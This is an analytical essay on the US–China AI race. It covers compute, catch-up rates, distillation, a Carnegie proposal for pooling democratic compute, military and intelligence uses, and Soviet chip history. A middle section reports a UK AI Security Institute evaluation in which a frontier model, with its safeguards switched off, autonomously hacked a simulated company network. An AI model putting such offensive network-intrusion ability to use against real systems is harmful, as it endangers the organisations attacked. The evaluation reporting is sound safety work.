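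In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues listed the large AI machines they could find. About 75% of the listed computing power was in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. The list covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their machines. The gap in private AI investment is much wider, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out state funds and much of what large companies spend from their own profits, so they probably exaggerate the difference in chips.

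A count by location also misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A national total does not show how much compute went into any one model, because it is spread over many labs and millions of users. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute that went into individual models. It also combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

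| Model | Version released | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 130 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| DeepSeek V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
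| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Compute doesn't predict well how these models rank on the index. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the operations. Grok 4 used about 120 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only two points higher, though it came out four months earlier. Some of this mismatch may be error, since Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as speculative. Still, every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American. A lab seems to need plenty of compute to lead, but even a lab with a great deal of it can use it badly.

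### Algorithmic progress and the length of a lead

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed result, as researchers find better designs, data and training methods. It lets a lab with fewer chips reach today's frontier later. If the compute needed halves every h months, and the leader has r times as much compute as the follower, the follower arrives after

t = h × log₂(r)

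months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated h at about eight months from more than 200 evaluations of models built between 2012 and 2023. A lab with a tenth of the compute must wait for 3.32 halvings, so it would be about 27 months behind. Their range for h was 5 to 14 months, which gives a delay of anywhere from 17 to 47 months.

Newer models suggest that followers catch up faster than this. The updated V3 came out nine months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used about an eighth of the compute and scored higher. This implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved every three months, a rate that would put a lab with a tenth of the compute ten months behind. The comparison with GPT-4 gives a minimum rate of one halving every nine months, but V3 was much better than GPT-4, so the true rate was presumably higher. Alexander equates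 ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, which implies a halving every 3.6 to 7.2 months.

The three-month rate is uncertain because it comes from one pair of models, the compute figure for the American one is speculative, and Anthropic may not have trained it as cheaply as it could have. V3 may also have benefited from the outputs of other models, so three months is better understood as a rate of catching up, which includes copying, than as a rate of invention.

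The formula also assumes that the follower's compute stays constant and that the follower can use each new method as soon as anyone finds it. With h at eight months, the delay falls from 27 months to 16 if the follower's compute doubles every year. Secrecy about new methods lengthens the delay. The delay is also the time the follower needs to reach a fixed result, and the leader will have moved on by then.

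### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This is much less than the 27 months that a tenfold gap in compute would produce at the eight-month rate.

By 2026 the Chinese labs were building much larger models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine sets of problems. CAISI gave each model one ability score, on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given problem. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a problem about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

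DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. V4 Pro was within four points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the export controls, and outsiders can't repeat its private tests. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

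The same thing happened in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, scored it 57 and ranked it third in the world. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated a lag of less than two months from this score, but about five months from a preliminary ECI score. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, while the ECI gives more credit for hard tests that separate strong models. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests included no serious mathematics and nothing on hacking.

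Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability and placed it significantly below that of the newest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen (2026) gives the scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came close to the top of LiveBench, a general test, according to Bloomberg figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

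| Chinese model | Test | Gap to leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | UK and US hacking tests, July 2026 | 32.2% against an average of 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench, September 2026 | 81.1 points against 83.4 |

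The LiveBench gap fell from 15% earlier in the year to 3%, but percentage gaps like this shrink as scores approach 100. V4.1 Flash was 18.9 points short of 100 and the leader was 16.6 short, so the Chinese model's shortfall was still 14% larger. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Gaps in points also change sharply whenever a lab releases a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, and three days later 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026) put it three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 or 12 points. In hacking tests on three simulated networks, the British institute AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos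 5, which came out in June, a lag of roughly four months. It adds that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

All of these figures give the age of the American model that the Chinese one has matched. A defence ministry may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model, which will be longer if American progress has sped up. scaling01's central forecasts for matching Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, range from about nine to 11 months. Release dates also hide part of the lead. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public announcement. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair summary for general ability in 2026, with Chinese models closer on popular programming tasks and further behind on some unfamiliar ones.

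### Fast following

A state might prefer to follow six months behind at a fraction of the price rather than subsidise chips. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces a thread in which Gwern described fast following as China's actual approach, drawing on Stephen Hsu, an American physicist who had recently visited China. In Gwern's account, Chinese scientists avoid risky leaps but are excellent at follow-up work once they have a clear target, and nobody in China would spend a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiasm from the country's leaders. He expected China to let the Americans pay for the discoveries, catch up within a few years, and then sell the results more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did to Tesla. Gwern mainly argued that the United States was creating the race it feared.

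Hsu corrected part of this, writing that government and industry in China did coordinate their plans to stay at the frontier of AI. A reader also quoted Hsu's podcast, in which he had described national plans for data centres, electricity and chips. Gwern seems to have mistaken confidence for a lack of interest. China quickly followed other countries' AI models while also spending heavily on chips.

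Waiting can save a lot of money. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a follower can match the leader's $1 billion training run for $500 million eight months later, or for $250 million after 16 months. At the faster rate of catching up, it costs $250 million after six months. A state should wait if having the model six months sooner is worth less to it than the $750 million it would save. This may well be true for a health service, but it may not be for an army that expects a war next year.

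Gwern's forecasts from the same month have held up fairly well. In *The State of Chinese AI* he predicted that China would always be "just 6 months behind", and asked readers to check after 18 months whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks. Two years later the best models are still American. His doubt that Chinese labs would produce research others rushed to imitate held up less well, since labs around the world were copying R1 two months later.

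Alexander describes a similar Chinese plan. China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. In the meantime, it uses smuggled chips and stolen ideas to keep its models one or two years behind American ones instead of four or five, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans do. He considers this practical only for a government that does not expect AI to start improving itself rapidly, because if it did, a one-year lead could be decisive.

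Strange Loop Canon replied that too much of the argument depends on what China's leaders believe. Liang says he believes in superintelligence, which makes it harder to describe DeepSeek as interested only in applications. The Communist Party has often moved large amounts of capital quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity, so it could abandon fast following within a year or two. China also leads in electric cars, solar panels and 5G, and a follower that overtakes its rivals eventually becomes hard to distinguish from an innovator. Strange Loop Canon doesn't dispute the tenfold ratio, but questions how long it will last. If China can catch up in chips, small differences in efficiency will matter again. This seems right, so although fast following is a reasonable policy for now, it is a poor basis for predicting China's behaviour in 2030.

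### The limits of following

A lab that follows the leaders needs something to copy, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic stopped publishing most details of their model designs around 2023. Some ideas still leak out, and Heim joked that anyone who wants to know a model's design has to go to the right parties in San Francisco. A spy could do even better by stealing the finished model, which would fit on a few disks. But a government can't count on successful theft when it plans services such as hospitals.

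Distillation is more dependable. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba, another Chinese company, on R1's outputs, and the smaller model scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition that R1-Zero had taken. When DeepSeek instead put the same Alibaba model through large-scale reinforcement learning, which used much more compute, it scored only 47%.

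Anthropic has traced repeated attempts at distillation to Chinese labs, though nobody outside those labs knows how much of their progress distillation explains. The leader can also try to block it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that the Chinese lab Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The source was one anonymous person, who may have wanted to excuse the delay. But if the claim is true, a fast follower depends on a foreign supplier too, in this case for model answers to train on.

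Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced computing power in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses this access completely, according to The Business Times. Z.AI's new model may be delayed until 2027. Both labs have access to all of DeepSeek's published methods, but may still fall behind schedule without the chips. This is probably the best recent evidence that compute matters, though it consists of forecasts by people with a grievance about the rule.

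Even a perfect copy of a model needs chips to run on. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 208 billion operations. If ten million people each had it process 100,000 tokens a day, it would use as much compute in 16 days as DeepSeek used to train V3. Models that reason at length need even more compute per answer. In Heim's example, a model takes ten seconds to answer where an older one took one second, so the same chips serve a tenth as many people. A lab that serves fewer people earns less, learns less from its users and can buy fewer chips for its next model.

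In late 2024 this shortage was hard to see. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told ChinaTalk that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which suggested weak demand at least as much as ample supply. Since then, models have become more capable, so people have more reasons to use them.

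## The 2026 proposal for democracies to pool compute

Winning a race for better AI matters only if the winner can turn AI into military or economic strength. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make the fullest recent argument that compute gives a state this strength. They argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI, that the United States cannot build enough of them alone, and that democracies should therefore build them together. They consider the stakes enormous but oppose most subsidies.

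### What a year's delay costs

The first half of the paper models the finances of a data centre that draws 100 megawatts and runs Nvidia's GB200 chips. For each of ten countries, the model adds up twelve years of costs and revenue, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards, all discounted at about 6% a year. It assumes that each chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that chips are busy 70% of the time, and that revenue is the same everywhere. Countries therefore differ only in costs, taxes and speed. The model values the American data centre at roughly $10 billion and estimates how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

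| Change to an American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

Delay is the largest cost, but discounting alone gives almost the same figure. At a 6% discount rate, pushing every payment back by a year cuts present value by 5.7%, or $566 million on $10 billion. Delay therefore ranks first only if data centres are extremely profitable. If chip rents fell until the same data centre was worth $3 billion, a year's delay would cost about $170 million, much less than a doubling of electricity prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that power costs matter more when profits are low.

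The proposal estimates that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The American figure is based on Epoch AI's data, which gave averages of 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 for sites on the grid. The proposal raises these to 18 and 30, because queues have grown and the sample may favour fast projects. Without that adjustment the American average would be 19 months, shorter than the Emirates' 22. The proposal expresses only moderate-to-low confidence in its estimates for other countries, so the exact ranking is uncertain, though the gap between the United States and Germany is probably real.

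If time matters this much, a government can help a great deal without spending much. India has offered foreign data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than $500 million to one 100-megawatt site. Opening a year earlier would be worth about as much to the owner, and the government would keep its tax revenue. According to the proposal, subsidising electricity for data centres is probably a waste of money, because any project that can get power will make a profit anyway.

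Most of their domestic proposals concern the grid. Companies often file several speculative requests to connect the same project, and people in the industry report that two-thirds of requests are dropped when developers have to pay for them. Governments could charge for a place in the queue and move projects forward if their developers pay for new generation or agree to use less power at peak times. According to the International Energy Agency, the American and European grids could take another 110 gigawatts of data centres if these cut their demand 1% of the time. They would consider public money for transformers and turbines, but only where a lack of investment is holding up production. They also acknowledge that faster reviews might miss environmental damage.

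### Making the bloc larger

Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume governments can change the size of a bloc, whereas the sceptic who compared China's GDP with the OECD's in 2022 treated both sides as fixed. Investment deals and reliable access to chips can draw countries in, while tariffs on allies and erratic diplomacy can push them away. Earlier papers had made similar proposals. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged Washington to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in AI, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposed an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

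Pooling the chips that exist today would add little to the United States' lead over China. On the Carnegie figures for 2025, the United States already has 5.4 times as much advanced AI compute as China. The European Union has less than 5% of the world total, so adding all of it would raise the ratio to 5.7 at most. Even if every country except China joined, the ratio would reach only 6.1.

The coalition adds more in electricity. In 2024, China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States. The United States, its main allies and India together generated nearly three times as much as the United States alone, or about a fifth more than China. That lead depends on India, which is not an American treaty ally. India generates over 40% as much as the United States, and without it the two sides are roughly level. China is also limited by its supply of chips rather than electricity.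 According to the proposal, China has enough power for every chip it can plausibly make, and in 2025 it made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States, measured by computing power.

The strongest reason for a bloc is probably its control of supplies. The American lead depends on Dutch and Japanese machines and on Taiwanese and South Korean factories, and these governments' cooperation makes the export controls much harder to evade. Keeping these countries in the coalition limits China's compute as well as adding to the coalition's. Under the proposal, members would also speed up reviews of each other's investments and guarantee purchases of critical minerals, where China dominates processing. They would negotiate export rules that give members better access to chips.

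The proposal is less clear about what a member would get in return. It describes a loose network with no formal structure and no rule for sharing chips or models in a shortage. The paper argues that a government can tax and inspect a data centre on its soil, keep military data at home, and gain leverage by threatening to take the data centre offline, as oil producers do by threatening to cut supply. It also concedes that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would remain largely foreign-operated, and that the models running there would fall behind without updates from their developer. Hosting gives a government some bargaining power, but much less than owning the chips and the model.

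Members would also depend on American policy. In January 2025 Washington capped chip exports to most countries, and four months later announced plans to rescind the rule. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, concluded that the episode had shown other countries that the United States was willing to control their access to compute (CNAS, 2025). The Trump administration has since started Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain. *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, published by the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, supports the project but warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

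Relying on the Gulf states instead would be risky for Washington, even though they build quickly and have plenty of money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. In their scenario of a prolonged war, the Emirates fall from first place to sixth. The Gulf states also generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

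The proposal gives two main reasons for keeping democracies ahead. AI could free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on workers and soldiers who might turn against them. Such rulers also tend to punish people who report bad news, which makes accidents more likely, as at Chernobyl. A comfortable lead would also let democracies take more care over safety. But China may respond to the coalition by speeding up too. The proposal's stated aim is to shift relative progress, not necessarily to build faster overall, yet nearly all its domestic measures would speed up building.

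### Simulations and intelligence

In their model of national competition, Clancy and Naugle assume that a nation's power in AI follows from its total compute. They compare AI with air power, where a small fleet of the latest aircraft would do well against a larger fleet of old ones. That comparison suggests having the best model may matter more than having the most chips. How much each matters depends on what an army wants to do.

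Weapons simulation uses a lot of compute. To simulate an explosion or the air around a missile, a computer divides space into small cells and time into short steps. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight and usually requires steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. Ten times the compute therefore makes the cells only about 1.8 times narrower. If Gwern's missile engineers lost nine-tenths of their chips, they would still get results, but with cells about 1.8 times as wide.

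The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on simulation to check its ageing warheads. Its El Capitan supercomputer performs about 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second. Engineers designed those warheads on machines less than a hundred-millionth as fast, which was enough because they could also set off test explosions. Most of these simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips are increasingly designed for much lower precision, so a data centre for language models is an imperfect substitute for a weapons laboratory's computer.

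An intelligence agency can use AI to go through messages and satellite images that its analysts would never get to. Suppose it wants a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro to read a billion messages a day, each 200 tokens long. This takes about 4.2 × 10^22 operations a day. At the rate DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3, about 1,500 H800 chips could do it, which would cost around $45 million to buy. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each message, the agency would need at least 16,000 chips. Many states could afford the basic version. More compute would allow deeper analysis, but only of messages the agency had managed to intercept.

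### Hacking a network for $168

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the strongest public evidence so far that frontier AI has military uses. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network and, unlike its earlier ones, has no planted route for attackers to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

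The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder within hours. But the older model also faced no active defenders, and it still failed.

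For a state that wants to attack networks, the result mainly shows the value of access to one model. At $168 a run, one run against each of 100,000 networks would cost $16.8 million, far less than one modern fighter aircraft. Real attacks would cost more, but the price would have to rise enormously before a government ran short of compute.

OpenAI needed a very large amount of compute to develop the model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a country that spends heavily on general AI may get a cyber weapon without aiming for one, though other countries can still rent, steal or copy one. Britain has little compute of its own, but its institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with the safeguards off. This kind of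 access may be the most valuable thing an ally can offer, though permission to test a model does not imply permission to attack with it.

States without such an ally can wait for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's older test network, open models trailed the leading models by about seven months, according to The Decoder. A full-length test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper models got less far. The institute cautions that its findings on this gap don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

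Attackers are already using AI in ways that don't require a national stock of chips. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the rise largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses that their victims had failed to fix.

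### Small models in Ukraine

The evidence from drones gives even less support to the idea that compute decides military power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into it. Its main example is Ukraine, whose army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. The army runs these models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data centre chip.

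Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres before the target. A small model on board can keep the target in view and steer the drone without the link. A jammed drone could not reach a larger model in a distant data centre, and it could not carry the hardware to run one. Samsung makes the Orin chip with an 8-nanometre process that was several years behind the leading edge when the chip came out. SMIC can already match that process, so China does not need a leading-edge fab to make chips for weapons like these.

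Gupta and Reddie argue that what matters is the cost of destroying a target compared with the cost of replacing it. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and hits its target one time in five, so each hit costs $5,000. If a $300 computer raises the hit rate to three in five, each hit costs about $2,200. Both figures are small compared with the price of a tank worth several million dollars, but with the computer an army needs only a third as many drones per tank.

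They therefore want governments to regulate AI according to what it can do. Officials would test how quickly a system finds a working attack on software, or how well it recognises targets through damaged sensors, instead of counting the operations used to train it. They also argue that compute limits are politically fragile. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Opponents had no agreed standard for judging the decision because no one had defined the harm the limits were supposed to prevent.

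The argument is convincing for drones but less so for other weapons. Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Chinese firms can build strong models on permitted chips, but DeepSeek's H800s were legal only because of a gap in the first export controls. The Zero Energy result shows that the newest frontier models can succeed where a slightly older one fails in hacking, which Gupta and Reddie list among the dangers. They don't claim that compute is irrelevant, and the evidence from Ukraine doesn't show what a much stronger model could have added to planning or logistics. Both armies can also get cheap chips, so the advantage probably goes to the side that builds more drones and updates their software faster, which depends more on factories and engineers than on data centres.

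### Faster research

Compute might also help a state invent better weapons. The gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose engineers developing a missile spend 80% of their time on design and programming and 20% on physical tests. If AI makes the design and programming ten times faster, the project takes 28% of the original time. Making them a hundred times faster only reduces this to about 21%, because the engineers still have to build the missile and fire it. Beyond a certain point, a defence ministry would gain more from another test range than from another data centre.

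AI research is different because the tests are also training runs, so more chips can speed up both the AI systems that propose experiments and the experiments themselves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a cycle in which a lab with more compute trains better models, wins more customers and gets better tools for developing the next generation. This is the best reason to think an early lead in compute could grow into lasting power.

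### Who gains economically

Hosting a data centre brings construction work, some jobs and tax revenue. The Carnegie model's 100-megawatt site initially earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. But chips and other computing equipment account for 70–80% of the cost of building it, and most host countries import them. In the United States, electricity costs less than 5% of revenue under the model's basic assumptions. The profit goes to the owner, so a host that waives taxes to attract the project keeps only a small part of the money.

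The larger benefit comes from what firms can do with AI, from discovering drugs to writing software. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that nearby compute helps, especially where robots or self-driving cars need an answer in a fraction of a second. For most present uses, the delay from using distant compute hardly matters, and a company can rent compute in another country. Customers are also important in their own model, where a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data centre's value, more than twice the Emirates' 3.5% advantage over the United States.

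Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, goes further in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power only when they spread through the whole economy. He disputes the common view that a country rises by inventing a major technology and dominating the industry around it. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades, and it favours countries that train many ordinary engineers over those with the most brilliant inventors.

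Suppose one country invents a technology that raises productivity by 40% wherever people use it, but only 5% of its economy uses it. Its total output rises by 2%. If a second country copies an inferior version that raises productivity by 20%, but half of its economy uses it, its output rises by 10%.

Ding tests his theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's success less to its cotton industry than to the spread of machinery across many trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines. In the second, Germany led in chemistry and made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts and its colleges trained many mechanical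 engineers. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips during the 1980s, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it failed to do so because American companies outside electronics made better use of computers, helped by universities that quickly expanded the teaching of software engineering.

He has applied the same reasoning to China. In a 2023 article on what he calls China's diffusion deficit, he reported that China ranked on average about 14th in the world on indicators of inventing technology and about 47th on indicators of adopting it. This counts against the view that China can trail in AI models and still win by putting AI into factories sooner, although the figures date from 2020 and China has since installed industrial robots very quickly.

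If Ding is right, a government should spend more on training engineers and helping ordinary firms adopt AI, and less on trying to own the best model. It would still need compute to run the models, but could rent much of it. But his theory rests on three cases, which can't rule out other explanations, such as the size of the American market. It also concerns economic leadership over several decades, so it is of little help to a country that expects a war in three years.

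The most serious reply is that no earlier technology, including the dynamo and the steam engine, could do research or advise its buyers on how to install it. AI that does both could lengthen the inventor's lead and make Ding's engineers less of a bottleneck. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and AI doubles its speed of research, while the follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader is ahead by 18 months of progress at the old pace.

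But the follower may get the same improvement six months later. The gap would then grow from six months to a year of progress at the old pace, and stop there. Because both sides would be moving twice as fast, the follower would still reach each advance only six months after the leader. The lead would keep growing only if the follower couldn't automate its own research, perhaps because it had too few chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments. So far, there is no clear sign that Chinese labs are falling further behind.

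Even if the leader pulled away, its companies would still have to put the results to use. AI can write a hospital's software in a day, but the hospital still has to test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators.

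## Earlier chip races: the Soviet Union and Japan

The Soviet Union and Japan both spent public money to catch up with the United States in computing. The Soviet Union built a city for the purpose in the 1960s, but in 1986 it was still about five years behind in chips. By then Japanese companies had about 75% of the market for memory chips. Yet in the mid-1970s Japan's output was about a third of America's, while American intelligence put Soviet output at more than half. The size of the economy, which the sceptic in the 2022 argument relied on heavily, therefore can't explain why Japan did better.

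### A city for chips

On 4 May 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, visited a design bureau in Leningrad and admired a small computer and a tiny radio. The bureau's director, Filipp Staros, was really Alfred Sarant, an American engineer who had left the United States in 1950. According to *Physics Today*, some people call him the father of Soviet microelectronics. Malashevich and Malashevich's *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, an account by two insiders, gives most of the credit to Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the electronics industry. Shokin had arranged the visit, held a rehearsal the day before and brought a draft decree.

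The government's August decree turned a half-built town near Moscow, later named Zelenograd, into a centre for chip research, with institutes for circuits, machines and materials, and pilot factories to test their work. By 1971 the centre employed 12,800 people. In 1976 the state built a larger organisation around it, with 39 enterprises in several cities and almost 80,000 staff.

Soviet engineers did some original work, but they also copied from the start. Boris Malin, a semiconductor specialist, came home from a year in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first chips on sale in the United States. Shokin looked at it under a microscope and ordered his engineers to copy it, according to a book passage in CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Soviet Union and its allies later based their Ryad mainframes, large computers used by ministries and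 factories, on IBM's designs. This saved them much of the research and let them run IBM's software.

In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates (1985) circulated an American government paper that traced most Soviet chips to Western originals. One copy of Intel's 8080A processor even included the American part number in its own. The paper also estimated that Moscow set aside half a billion roubles a year to obtain Western equipment and documents.

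### How far behind?

How far the Soviet Union lagged in chips depends on whether one compares the first laboratory chips or factory output. Malashevich and Malashevich write that Angstrem, a firm in Zelenograd, produced a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1975, a year after Intel, and a 64-kilobit chip in 1979, at almost the same time as Intel. They estimate that Zelenograd lagged by zero to three years between 1964 and 1980.

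The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which customers first received equivalent products, and found longer lags. It estimated that the 64-kilobit chip had probably reached only sample production by the early 1980s. The CIA's earlier report *USSR* found that Soviet output of electronic instruments had grown by 15% a year for a decade but was still about ten years behind technically. The table adds figures from a 1983 intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, and from a 1986 conference of American experts, summarised in the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987).

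| Date | Technology | Soviet lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1979 | First memory chips of each generation | Up to 1 year | Malashevich and Malashevich |
| 1976 | Electronic instruments | About 10 years | CIA |
| 1983 | Military technology in general | About 5 years, but up to 15 in parts of computing | CIA |
| 1984 | Memory chips | 3–5 years | CIA |
| 1984 | Microprocessors | 4–6 years | CIA |
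| 1984 | Mainframes | 7–8 years | CIA |
| 1986 | Microelectronics in general | About 5 years | CIA |

The Soviet Union was much further behind in quantity. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundredth to a thousandth of that. The insiders agree that volume was the weak point, and write that the state lacked the money to expand its mass-production factories, so the pilot plants in Zelenograd had to fill the orders. This left engineers little room to try out new processes, and the lag grew from about 1980.

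### Why the Soviet effort failed

The experts at the 1986 conference thought the Soviet Union had the largest research establishment in the world. But it lacked investment in factories, and it wasted some of what it did invest because secrecy led separate groups to repeat each other's work.

Copying also limited how close the Soviet Union could get to the West. In the 1970s the capacity of the newest memory chips grew fourfold about every three years, so if a copy went into production five years after the original, the latest Western chip could already hold about ten times as much. Each generation was also harder to copy. According to the paper that Gates circulated, engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the complicated steps for making them. Copying an AI model is very different, because a stolen model works as soon as it is on suitable hardware,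 while whoever steals a chip still has to be able to manufacture it.

Soviet chip factories had poor yields, meaning that only a small share of their chips worked. A disc of silicon costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so a factory with a 10% yield pays five times as much per working chip as one with a 50% yield. Managers had to meet production quotas and often sacrificed quality to do so. Designers coped by building many processors from several simple chips each, where Western firms would have used one chip.

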